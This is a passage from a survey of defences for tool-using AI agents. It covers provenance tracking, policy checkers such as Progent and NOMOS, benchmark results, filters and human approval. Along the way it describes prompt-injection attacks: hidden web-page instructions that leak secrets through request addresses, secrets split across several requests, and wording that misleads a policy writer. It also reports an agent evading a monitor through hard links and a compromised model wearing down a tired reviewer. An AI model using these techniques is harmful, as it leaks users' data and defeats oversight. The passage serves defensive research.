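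Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can refer to earlier calls, so it can block an upload of a file that the agent recently copied from the inventory. But if the agent makes two copies in a row, the policy needs a second rule, and a third copy needs another. A broader rule could block uploads of anything written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block unrelated files. Sistla and colleagues wrote the rival policies themselves, so experts in those systems might do somewhat better, but none of the three systems keeps a label on each file.

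Tether does, and it handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read existing files, but its changes go into the temporary layer.
2. It records the system calls and holds each outgoing web request in a local proxy.
3. It translates this activity into a small set of actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
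4. It checks each action against the policy, using the current labels.
5. If the policy allows every action, it makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether has to hold web requests before they leave, because it cannot undo one that has reached another company's server. It decides whether to release each request based on what the command has done so far.

In the example, copying the inventory gives `report.txt` the label Sensitive. A rule that allows uploads only of Public files then permits line 1 and blocks line 3, no matter how many copies are made. If an agent copied a payroll over Bob's proposal, the labels would reveal it, but a rule based on file names would miss it.

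As under Denning's rule, a file that a script writes takes on the labels of the files the script has read, even if the script writes only today's date to it.

### What Tether proves and what it tests

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule never cancels a refusal by another rule in the same policy, that no rule can bypass a policy marked as required, and that the order of rules doesn't matter. A refused action also leaves the labels unchanged. For the policy in their experiments, they proved seven further properties over action sequences of any length, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network.

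All of these proofs start from the translated actions. If Tether overlooks a system call that copies a secret, the policy will still apply its rules correctly, but to the wrong labels. The team tested the translation with randomly generated scripts and with an agent told to get past the monitor. The agent initially succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of testing and repair, its success rate was zero. The trusted base still includes the translation code, the tracing software, the network proxy and the operating system's kernel.

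Sistla and colleagues tested the whole system by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

These figures probably overstate how well Tether works. They cover only runs in which Tether could model every action, which excluded runs with background processes or databases. The team also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so the figures do not show how well it would suit unfamiliar work. The runs were recordings, so no agent could respond to a refusal by trying something else.

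Even a perfect record of system calls is not enough to detect some attacks. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need a judgment about content, such as whether a change to a permitted code file is malicious. Relying on system calls can also cause false alarms. Seventeen of these came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

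### Leaks through permitted web requests

A rule that lets an agent read web pages also lets it send data, because it can put the data in the address it requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how an attacker can use this. They asked an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent's software automatically loaded a preview into the model's context. Instructions hidden in the page told the agent to make a further web request containing a secret from that context.

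The agent contacted the researchers' collection server in 423 of 480 attack runs and in none of the 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the final answer would have missed the leak. The success rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, put the secret directly in its context, and gave it almost no safety instructions.

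They then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of runs with a leak from 100% to 67%, and adding markers around the page's text brought it to 57%. A list of approved domains reduced it to zero, although the agent tried to send the secret in every run. That result follows from the setup, since the attacker's domain was not on the list.

Attacks that use approved domains are harder to block. Lan and colleagues note that attackers can use legitimate sites they have compromised, or trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Anyone can open an account on a site such as GitHub, so a rule that specifies only the domain may allow an upload to an attacker's account. A stricter rule would also have to specify the account, and a network proxy can enforce it only if it can decrypt the request.

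Inspecting request contents also has limits. When the hidden instructions told the agent to split the secret across several requests, the share of runs with recognisable sensitive data in the first request fell from 97% to 26%. A provenance rule would not depend on recognising the secret, but over-tainting would cause it to block many of the requests that web research requires.

### When an approved call changes meaning

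A check on a tool call also assumes that the tool will do what its description says. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses GitHub's official tool server to show that this can stop being true between the check and the call taking effect. A request to create a repository that doesn't specify whether it should be private creates a private one in version 1.4 but a public one in version 1.3.

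Suppose an agent writes the request while version 1.4 is running. Before the user approves it, the operator rolls back to version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault. The approved call then runs unchanged and publishes the repository. This can happen without an attack, but an attacker who controls the routing between servers could cause it on purpose.

Two test versions of Microsoft's Azure tool server had a similar difference. When one setting was left out, one version blocked access from the public network and the other allowed it. Comparing tools' descriptions doesn't always reveal such changes. One release of DBHub, a database tool, changed data in its read-only mode, while a later release with the same description blocked such changes.

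Kim and Kang's remedy ties each call to the server version whose description the model read. The gateway sends the call to that version while it is available. After that version retires, one successor may take over, but only if the system had already recorded the successor when the model wrote the call and an analysis of the successor's source code shows that this particular call stays within its approved effects. A final check confirms the server's identity just before the call takes effect.

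They tested six approved calls after version 1.4 had been retired and only 1.3 remained. Three calls explicitly asked for a private repository, and three left the setting out. Approving version 1.3 for every call let all six run and made three repositories public. Requiring the original version blocked all six. Checking each call separately let the three safe calls run and blocked the other three.

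The method depends on people reading the relevant source code and describing it correctly. Their descriptions worked unchanged for 29 of 32 official releases of four tools, and the other three needed review. For GitHub, a simple rule refusing any call that leaves out the privacy setting would also have helped, because a change in the default would then have no effect. But a rule about arguments could not have caught the fault in DBHub, which ignored its own read-only mode.

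The check and the tool can also resolve the same name to different resources. A permitted file path may be a link to a different file, or someone may replace the file after the check. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) therefore requires tool runtimes to resolve each resource to a single standard name. This is one of the paper's eight requirements for runtimes, and another is that each approval works only once.

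### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof is hard to meet when the agent has a shell. If the check runs under the agent's user account, one command might stop it or remove the setting that sends traffic through a proxy.

Makers of enforcement products separate the policy check from the agent. AWS places it outside both the agent and the tools, because a model that an attacker can mislead cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits. NVIDIA's OpenShell enforces its policies in a separate process and locks the rules for files and processes when the sandbox starts.

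OpenShell's network rules can change while an agent is running, which is useful when a long job turns out to need another website. But whoever can change the rules becomes part of the trusted base. If the agent could change them, it could approve the attacker's site.

The data a policy relies on needs the same protection as the policy and the code that enforces it. For example, a rule that limits emails to colleagues may depend on the staff directory. If the agent can edit that directory, an attacker can make the agent add an outside address as an employee's and then send Bob's document there, without changing the policy or the code.

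## Who writes the policy, and what a wrong one costs

A policy that is protected from the agent can still have wrong rules. If a rule is too loose, the attacker's action passes the check, and if it is too strict, the agent cannot do what the user asked. A bank that runs one agent for one purpose can have its staff write the rules by hand, but a general assistant may get a different request every few minutes, which is too often for people to write a policy for each one. Researchers have therefore had language models write the rules, but these models make mistakes and an attacker may be able to mislead them.

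### Where a model enters

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a model writes a policy for each request using only context that the operator trusts, so text planted in an email should not influence the rules. Progent's model also writes a policy for each request, but revises it as the agent works. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a document that an organisation already has, such as an airline's refund rules. A model turns it into enforceable rules once, before any agent runs. FORGE includes a translator that does the same in Datalog.

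| Source of the policy | What a model does | What checks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Nothing | The author's review, sometimes with a tool that finds overlapping rules |
| Conseca | Writes a policy for each request from trusted context | No deterministic check |
| Progent | Writes a policy for each request and proposes changes during the task | A solver finds changes that would allow more, and these need approval |
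| NOMOS | Matches each clause of a written policy to a condition and a set of tools | Fixed tests on each rule, a vote over five attempts and a replay of recorded runs |
| FORGE's translator | Translates a written policy into Datalog | Checks that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a requirement behind it |

In each case, ordinary code then applies the finished rules as written, including any mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues require FORGE's policy to be fixed before the agent starts, because nothing guarantees that rules a model writes for a new task match what the user wants. As a result, FORGE cannot adapt to a request that the policy's author did not foresee.

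Rules that a model writes may also be incomplete. Yu and colleagues cite tests with simulated robots in which generated AgentSpec rules missed 29% of the hazards, although about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous.

### How Progent changes a policy during a task

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". Progent's policy writer starts with only the request and the tool descriptions, so its first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to Slack. The agent can't do this unless the policy changes to let it read other emails and send Slack messages.

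However, the need for these permissions comes to light in a tool's result, which is also where an attacker's instructions arrive. Progent handles each result in four steps:

1. A model decides whether the call could make a policy change necessary. It gets the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
2. If a change may be necessary, a model writes a new policy, this time with access to the result.
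3. A constraint solver compares the new policy with the old one.
4. A change that adds no permissions takes effect at once. A change that adds any permission needs approval.

Leaving the result out of the first step prevents text in that result from triggering an update, but text the agent read earlier may still have influenced the call. In the second step, an attacker's text can influence the proposed rules directly, so the solver has to provide the protection.

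Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it removes a hundred permissions and adds one. The solver cannot try every possible call, because an argument such as the text of a message can take endlessly many values. Instead, Progent turns the rules for each tool into a logical formula, Φ. For a set of arguments v, the formula is true if at least one allow rule matches and no forbid rule does. The new policy is a narrowing if, for every tool and all possible arguments,

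Φ′(v) ⇒ Φ(v)

The solver searches for a counterexample, meaning arguments that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If the old policy allows Slack messages to anyone and the new one allows them only to `alice`, there is no counterexample, so the change is a narrowing. If an injected instruction causes the policy writer to allow emails to the attacker, any such email is a counterexample and the change needs approval. The operator can leave approval to a person, set a rule for each tool, or have Progent accept or refuse all expansions.

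### What the confinement guarantee covers

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same, but never grow:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls everything the policy writer produces during the task. But the solver compares each policy only with the one before it, so it cannot correct a first policy that was too broad or an expansion that somebody approved by mistake.

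The policy writer can also narrow a policy wrongly. The user's request about Bob's document contains neither his address nor the file name, so the first policy might allow emails to anyone. If an attacker has put their own address in the meeting notes, the policy writer may narrow the permitted recipients to that address. The solver accepts the change because the old policy already allowed emails to the attacker. The agent can now send the document only to the attacker, and the guarantee still holds. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the task could get the policy writer to remove permissions that the agent still needs.

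### Progent's results

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues hand-wrote the layer of the policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, and GPT-4o wrote and updated the rest. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten agent scenarios, they used only generated policies, and the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. With rules written by hand, they could reduce the ASB rate to zero.

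Progent approved every policy expansion automatically in both tests. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to simulate a careless user, but it also means that the confinement guarantee did not contribute to the results, which mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. It was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but that test assumed the reviewer would always refuse a malicious address or unrestricted money transfers.

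Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to consider. The share could be much higher in tasks where the agent works out most of its steps as it goes.

Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking suite to compare it with NOMOS, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as both agent and policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, while utility without attacks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. All 16 attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user had not named the recipient's account, such as a request to pay a bill "like last month". A policy written from such a request cannot restrict payments to the right account, just as one written from the request about Bob's document cannot restrict emails to the right address.

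### An attack on the policy writer

An attacker who knows how Progent works can target the model that writes its policies. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, one of them automated. In their tests, these raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when every policy expansion was approved.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a security company that builds products on this kind of enforcement, reported a similar test with a much weaker model. They used Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and policy writer and tested it on the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, so that the policy writer would allow it. They ran the study three times and averaged the results.

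| Suite | Attack success: undefended | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack: undefended | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

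The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably for a reason unrelated to Progent's strength. To succeed, an injected text has to get the agent to make a tool call and get the policy writer to allow it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the reassuring wording meant for the policy writer made the agent less likely to make the call.

The study also used a single template and did not revise it when it failed, whereas the attackers who broke twelve other defences kept improving their texts. Three repetitions showed that the result is reproducible, but they used the same template on the same tasks. The study did not test an attack that used only tools the policy already allowed, which could succeed without misleading the policy writer.

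The choice of model also limits the result. Qwen2.5-7B ignored every injection in the workspace suite even without a defence, so that suite can't be used to measure Progent's security. Excluding that suite, the three mean attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. A stronger model might write better policies, but it might also carry out complicated injected instructions more reliably.

The test gives clearer evidence of Progent's drawbacks. Utility under the standard attack fell by 18 points on average, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger policy writer might have done better here too.

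### Turning a written policy into rules

A company that already has a written policy can avoid generating rules for each request. NOMOS splits the policy into clauses and has a model match each clause to the tools it should govern and to a condition from a fixed list, which people write once for each domain. NOMOS repeats this five times, tests every proposed rule with ordinary code, and keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.

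Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. For an online shop, the policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Other rules required the customer's approval just to look something up, or depended on an argument that the tool did not have.

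The tests repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate experiment without the tests or the vote, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 shop rules could not function. A frontier model made some of the same kinds of mistakes, so the tests are still needed with a better model.

A rule can also run without errors but have the wrong effect. A telephone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should request it. Yu and colleagues found this error by applying the rules to recordings of an agent running without enforcement. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

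Replay can miss a mistake that affects few of the recorded calls. The airline's policy barred customers from modifying basic economy flights but let them upgrade to another cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues had written separate rules by hand to measure compliance, but these contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

Some clauses never became rules. The compiler proposed rules from 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12. FORGE checks that every requirement has a rule, which is meant to find such gaps, and that the document supports every rule. It can also search the Datalog rules for contradictions and for rules that have no effect. But Palumbo and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the translation, since the original document may be ambiguous.

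### Legitimate work that the rules block

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each suite and compiled it with NOMOS. They tested the compiled rules with Gemma 4 26B as the agent.

| Suite | Attack success: no policy | NOMOS | Utility without attacks: no policy | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
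| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Most of these policies have some version of a rule that blocks an action if the user did not name its target, such as a person, a channel or a web address. In the Slack tasks, the agent usually has to find the target by reading messages or web pages, so the rule blocks the user's work along with the attack. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the account number appears only in the bill file. NOMOS blocks both payments to the attacker's account and the legitimate payment.

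An earlier version of the Slack policy had higher utility, at 57.1%, because one of its rules did nothing. The rule checked an argument called `recipient`, which the tools it governed did not have, so it never blocked a call. With this version, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After the compiler replaced the faulty condition with a broader one that worked, no attack succeeded and utility fell to 14.3%.

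The low attack success rates may be hard for a company to reproduce. Yu and colleagues knew which attacks the benchmark contained when they wrote the policies, and they revised the banking policy after it blocked legitimate tasks. They argue that the rules are general, since three of them cover nine attack goals in the banking suite, but they concede that several clauses for the other three suites name the attacks' targets.

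### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most benchmark tasks make it easy to write a policy from the request alone. If a user asks an AgentDojo agent to pay a bill in a named file, a model can predict that the agent will need to read the file and send the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan partway through. They add that the text the agent reads rarely contains instructions that help with the task, although the banking suite has some. A defence can therefore score well by keeping to the original plan and ignoring any instructions the agent reads later.

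AgentDyn has 60 tasks in which this does not work. They cover shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. They average 7.1 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 and 20 in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction it finds while working. For example, a bank may refuse a payment above $500 until the agent enters a code from an email, or an invitation to a GitHub project may require the agent to open a link. Pairing the tasks with 28 attack goals gives 560 security cases.

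The results for CaMeL, Progent and a third system, DRIFT, were as follows, with utility measured without attacks:

| Model | Utility: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
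| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.9% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the models tested, though it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' tests. If a bank asks for a code, CaMeL's program has no step for finding it, and the planner can't add one because it never sees the bank's message. A planner that expected the request could include a branch for it, but it would have to foresee every such obstacle.

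Choosing the tools in advance fails for a similar reason. A request to buy something does not mention email, so a model that selects tools from the request may leave out the one needed to fetch the code. AgentDojo's tool filter works this way, and agents built on these four models completed at most 8.3% of the tasks with it. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence, completed none with the filter.

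Progent can add tools during the task, but Li and colleagues found that its policy writer struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every tool the agent still needed. The solver's comparison could make such mistakes harder to undo, because restoring a permission that an update removed counts as an expansion. But Li and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Progent paper, so their results may not reflect this comparison.

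DRIFT also writes a plan and a set of constraints at the start, but its validator can permit departures from them. It kept more utility than Progent with every model, but with Claude and Llama it also let more attacks through. Three of the people who wrote AgentDyn had developed DRIFT, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The utility figures describe agents working without a user's help. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because they had often stopped to ask and left the task unfinished. In practice, a user could approve a new step or supply the code, which might recover some of the lost utility. Each of the 60 tasks accounts for 1.7 points, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 53.3% and zero is too large to be explained by the small number of tasks.

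### Why an airline agent did better with enforcement

Enforcement can also help an agent complete its tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and has to follow a company's written policy. They translated the policies for an airline and a shop into Datalog and ran every task four times with each of three models. The agents had the written policy in their prompts whether or not FORGE was enforcing it.

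Average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with enforcement. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. Average success on the shop tasks rose by about one point, to 87.4%.

The airline's gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked a call. Across 50 tasks and three models, FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. Success in those 33 rose by 31.1 points, enough to account for the whole increase in the average. For instance, when an agent tried to cancel an ineligible booking, FORGE refused the call and returned the reason, and the agent could still handle the request correctly.

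This improves the score because a forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, which τ²-Bench counts as a failed task. Blocking the cancellation prevents a failure that would otherwise be final. With NOMOS, Gemma 4 26B's success rate similarly rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on the airline tasks, but it did not change significantly on the shop's tasks. In AgentDyn, by contrast, many of the calls a defence blocks are steps the user needs.

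Writing a policy is also a different task in the two benchmarks. The airline's rules state which changes are allowed and under what conditions, so their author doesn't have to predict the agent's steps. The facts those rules depend on, such as the type of ticket or the reason for cancelling, come from the airline's records or from the customer, who can answer questions. But an AgentDyn agent has to take some of its next steps from websites and emails, which a policy against prompt injection has to treat as untrusted.

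In the airline test, FORGE was preventing the agent's own mistakes, because τ²-Bench has no attacker planting instructions. The result therefore does not show that an agent can be protected against prompt injection without losing utility. When FORGE enforced a policy against injections on AgentDojo, utility fell by 21 points.

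## What filters and human approval add to a policy check

A policy strict enough to stop every attack often blocks work that the user wants. An operator may therefore choose a looser policy and add another safeguard, usually a filter or a person who approves risky calls, to catch the attacks the policy allows. Filters and people both make mistakes, but the policy check limits the damage a mistake can do.

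With a filter in front of the model and a policy check behind it, an injected instruction succeeds only if the filter misses it, the model obeys it and the policy allows the resulting call. For a single attempt,

P(success) = P(filter misses) × P(model obeys, if missed) × [call ∈ A]

The last factor is 1 if the call belongs to the allowed set A, and 0 otherwise. A filter therefore changes nothing for calls outside A, which already fail. For calls inside A, a filter makes attacks succeed less often, but it does not make A smaller, so the worst that a successful attacker can do stays the same.

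### Four monitors and 33 attack variants

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested such combinations in a small simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read content such as emails and web pages. The other seven perform actions such as sending email, running shell commands or changing a setpoint (the value a control system tries to maintain). Separate code scored each run by checking whether any call that took effect went beyond what the user had authorised.

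They built four monitors of increasing strength and counted how many of 33 working attack variants each would let through:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The tool's name | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | The arguments as written | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, allowing for misleading ways of writing them | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this exact action, and where confidential data may go | 1 |

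The simple checks fail in the same way as an address pattern without its final dollar sign. In a simulation, an attacker who kept varying how the arguments were written succeeded in 84.6% of campaigns against the simple checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones. Without that variation, both kinds of check performed equally well, so a benchmark that left it out would not have shown the difference.

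The strongest monitor does well partly because its permissions are the same list of authorised actions that the scoring code uses. A real operator would not have a perfect list. The monitor's remaining failures are more informative than its low total.

### Adding a filter to the strongest monitor

In the same simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues put two probabilistic defences, spotlighting and a detector, in front of the monitor. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can tell it from instructions. The detector is a language model that looks for injections. The researchers simulated an attacker with one attempt, an adaptive attacker with up to 25, and a compromised model that always does what the attacker wants.

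| Defence | Attack success: one attempt | Up to 25 attempts | Compromised model | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Strongest monitor | 4% | 8% | 23% | 98% |
| All three | 0% | 8% | 23% | 93% |

The filter nearly eliminated successful single attempts but did not help against the other two attackers. The 23% is three of the 13 tasks, in which the attacker could do harm through an action the policy permits, such as writing a false statement in a report. These harms were mild on the study's scale, averaging 0.69 out of 10 across all runs, compared with 10 without a defence.

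The result for 25 attempts depends on the assumption that filters weaken as an attacker keeps trying. A test with a real model contradicted another of the simulation's assumptions, that attack wordings can be ranked by strength on a single scale. One wording worked half the time, while a supposedly stronger one worked in only 4% of cases.

The team then ran the tasks with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested each defence on 156 attacks and 78 harmless runs per model.

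| Defence | 7B: attack success | 7B: legitimate tasks completed | 1.5B: attack success | 1.5B: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | 66% | 50% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 0% | 100% | 10% | 37% |
| Strongest monitor | 8% | 99% | 1% | 71% |
| All three | 0% | 100% | 0% | 44% |

With only the monitor in place, the 7B model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attacks, and the monitor let 12 of the 156 attacks through. These were all 12 attack runs of one task, in which the injected instruction was to falsify a pressure report. Adding the filter stopped all 12.

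This is evidence that a filter can prevent harm that a policy allows, but it comes from a single task. The scoring code may also have missed paraphrases, because it counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

On the 1.5B model, the monitor raised task completion from 50% to 71% by blocking mistakes. Without a defence, the model had made unauthorised calls in 40% of harmless runs. Adding the filter reduced completion to 44%, probably because its detector was the same small model with a different prompt and raised many false alarms. Operators therefore need to measure a filter's effect on task completion again whenever they change the model behind it.

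The filter alone also stopped every attack on the 7B model, but those attacks were fixed texts, and filters that stop fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. The monitor is still useful because it blocks the severe actions even if an attacker finds a wording that gets past the filter.

### Screening requests and auditing answers

A policy check applies only to tool calls, but some attacks do their damage before or after one. Tallam and Miller propose adding filters to CaMeL at both points.

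The first would screen the user's request, which CaMeL trusts even if it includes pasted text such as a CV. Tallam and Miller would check the reputation of any web addresses, look for phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and measure how unusual the text is. They report that this takes less than five milliseconds in internal tests. But they also cite findings that filters based on known patterns block fewer than 30% of new jailbreak strategies, and their screen relies partly on such patterns.

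An injection can also read like ordinary office correspondence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter on 8,400 emails. Some contained a false claim that the user had authorised an action, and others were similar but had no such claim. The filter scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It read only the emails, which don't show what the user has actually authorised.

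The second filter would audit the agent's answers. Suppose a PDF contains an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user may then follow it. No policy on the agent's calls can stop that, because the user sends the email. The audit would look for such instructions, suspicious links and contradictions with the task. In support, Tallam and Miller cite language models' accuracy of over 90% on a benchmark that tests whether one sentence contradicts another, but this is weak evidence of how well the models would spot planted instructions.

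They also propose sorting actions into three tiers of risk, to recover some of the tasks CaMeL blocks and to reduce the number of approvals:

- Green actions only read public or openly shared data, and need a basic check of where their arguments came from.
- Yellow actions change something in the user's own environment, and need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
- Red actions are irreversible or visible to outsiders, and need CaMeL's full checks as well as multi-factor approval.

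The tiers are rules rather than a filter, so any gain in utility comes from allowing more actions. Some green actions may be riskier than they look, because requests for web pages can leak data. Sending Bob's document would be a red action, so the user could notice a wrong address or file.

Tallam and Miller did not test the combination end to end. Their estimate that tiers preserve over 90% of legitimate workflows comes from studies of other access-control systems.

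### A filter and a tool gate in LivePI

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a filter and a policy check together in *LivePI*. They ran the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with live test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models. Without the added defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded.

The filter searches incoming text for six kinds of pattern, including attempts to override instructions or impersonate an administrator. A separate gate then applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. If several rules apply, the gate applies the strictest decision. The filter's score is one of the gate's inputs, so it can make a decision stricter but cannot cancel a refusal. The gate also tracks whether the session has accessed secrets and, if it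 has, reviews later calls that could send data out.

The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the gate interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls, sending eight to a person and blocking one.

Both results are probably better than an operator could expect elsewhere. The seven rules that Zhao and colleagues added for this test cover matters such as wallets, firewalls and email, and they closely match the attackers' five goals. Many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside these rules. One rule covers reading and searching email, so an assistant that manages an inbox all day might need approval much more often.

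They did not report how much each layer contributed, but the gate probably stopped the group-chat attacks that were plain requests, for example to transfer cryptocurrency. Such requests do not match any of the filter's patterns. Without the defence, all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded with every model, because OpenClaw presents messages from anyone in a group to the model in the same form as messages from its owner.

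The zero also includes calls that the gate sent to a person, which Zhao and colleagues counted as intercepted. They don't say how many there were. In practice, each of these calls would succeed if the person approved it.

### Simulated reviewers, fatigue and a budget

Aljumaily and colleagues used their simulation to study when a system should ask a person for approval. They gave each tool a severity score, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing a setpoint, and scored any call that sends out confidential data at 10. One version asked for approval of calls scored 8 or higher. Another also asked for approval of calls scored 3 or higher once the session was tainted.

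Requesting approval only for severe calls added nothing, because the strongest monitor had already blocked every severe attack. Requesting approval because of taint reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and mean harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but required 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task. Raising the taint trigger's minimum severity from 3 to 5 removed the benefit, because the remaining attacks used the file-writing tool. An operator who requires approval only for the most dangerous tools may therefore be reviewing calls that the policy already controls and missing calls that it cannot evaluate.

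The simulated reviewer notices a malicious request with probability

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

Here, L represents reviewer fatigue, measured as the average number of approval requests per legitimate task. The exponent k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With L at 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of malicious requests at first, but only 36% when k is 10.

When the reviewer tired in this way and there was no monitor, a compromised model could keep asking until the reviewer agreed, and it carried out a severe action in every run. Without fatigue, it still did so in 92.6% of runs. A reviewer who catches nine in ten malicious requests has a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25.

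Aljumaily and colleagues therefore tested an approval budget. After a fixed number of requests in a run, the system denies all further ones automatically.

| Requests allowed per run | No monitor: runs with a severe action | No monitor: legitimate tasks completed | Strongest monitor: mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 0.24 |
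| No limit | 100% | 99.5% | 0.24 |

The budget is a deterministic rule that limits how many chances the attacker gets. But an attacker can also use up the budget and make the system refuse the user's own requests.

None of these figures measures how real people behave. The reviewer's formula, the severity scores and the reliability of the taint labels are assumptions. The team did not run human approval or taint tracking with the Qwen models.

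### How carefully people review requests

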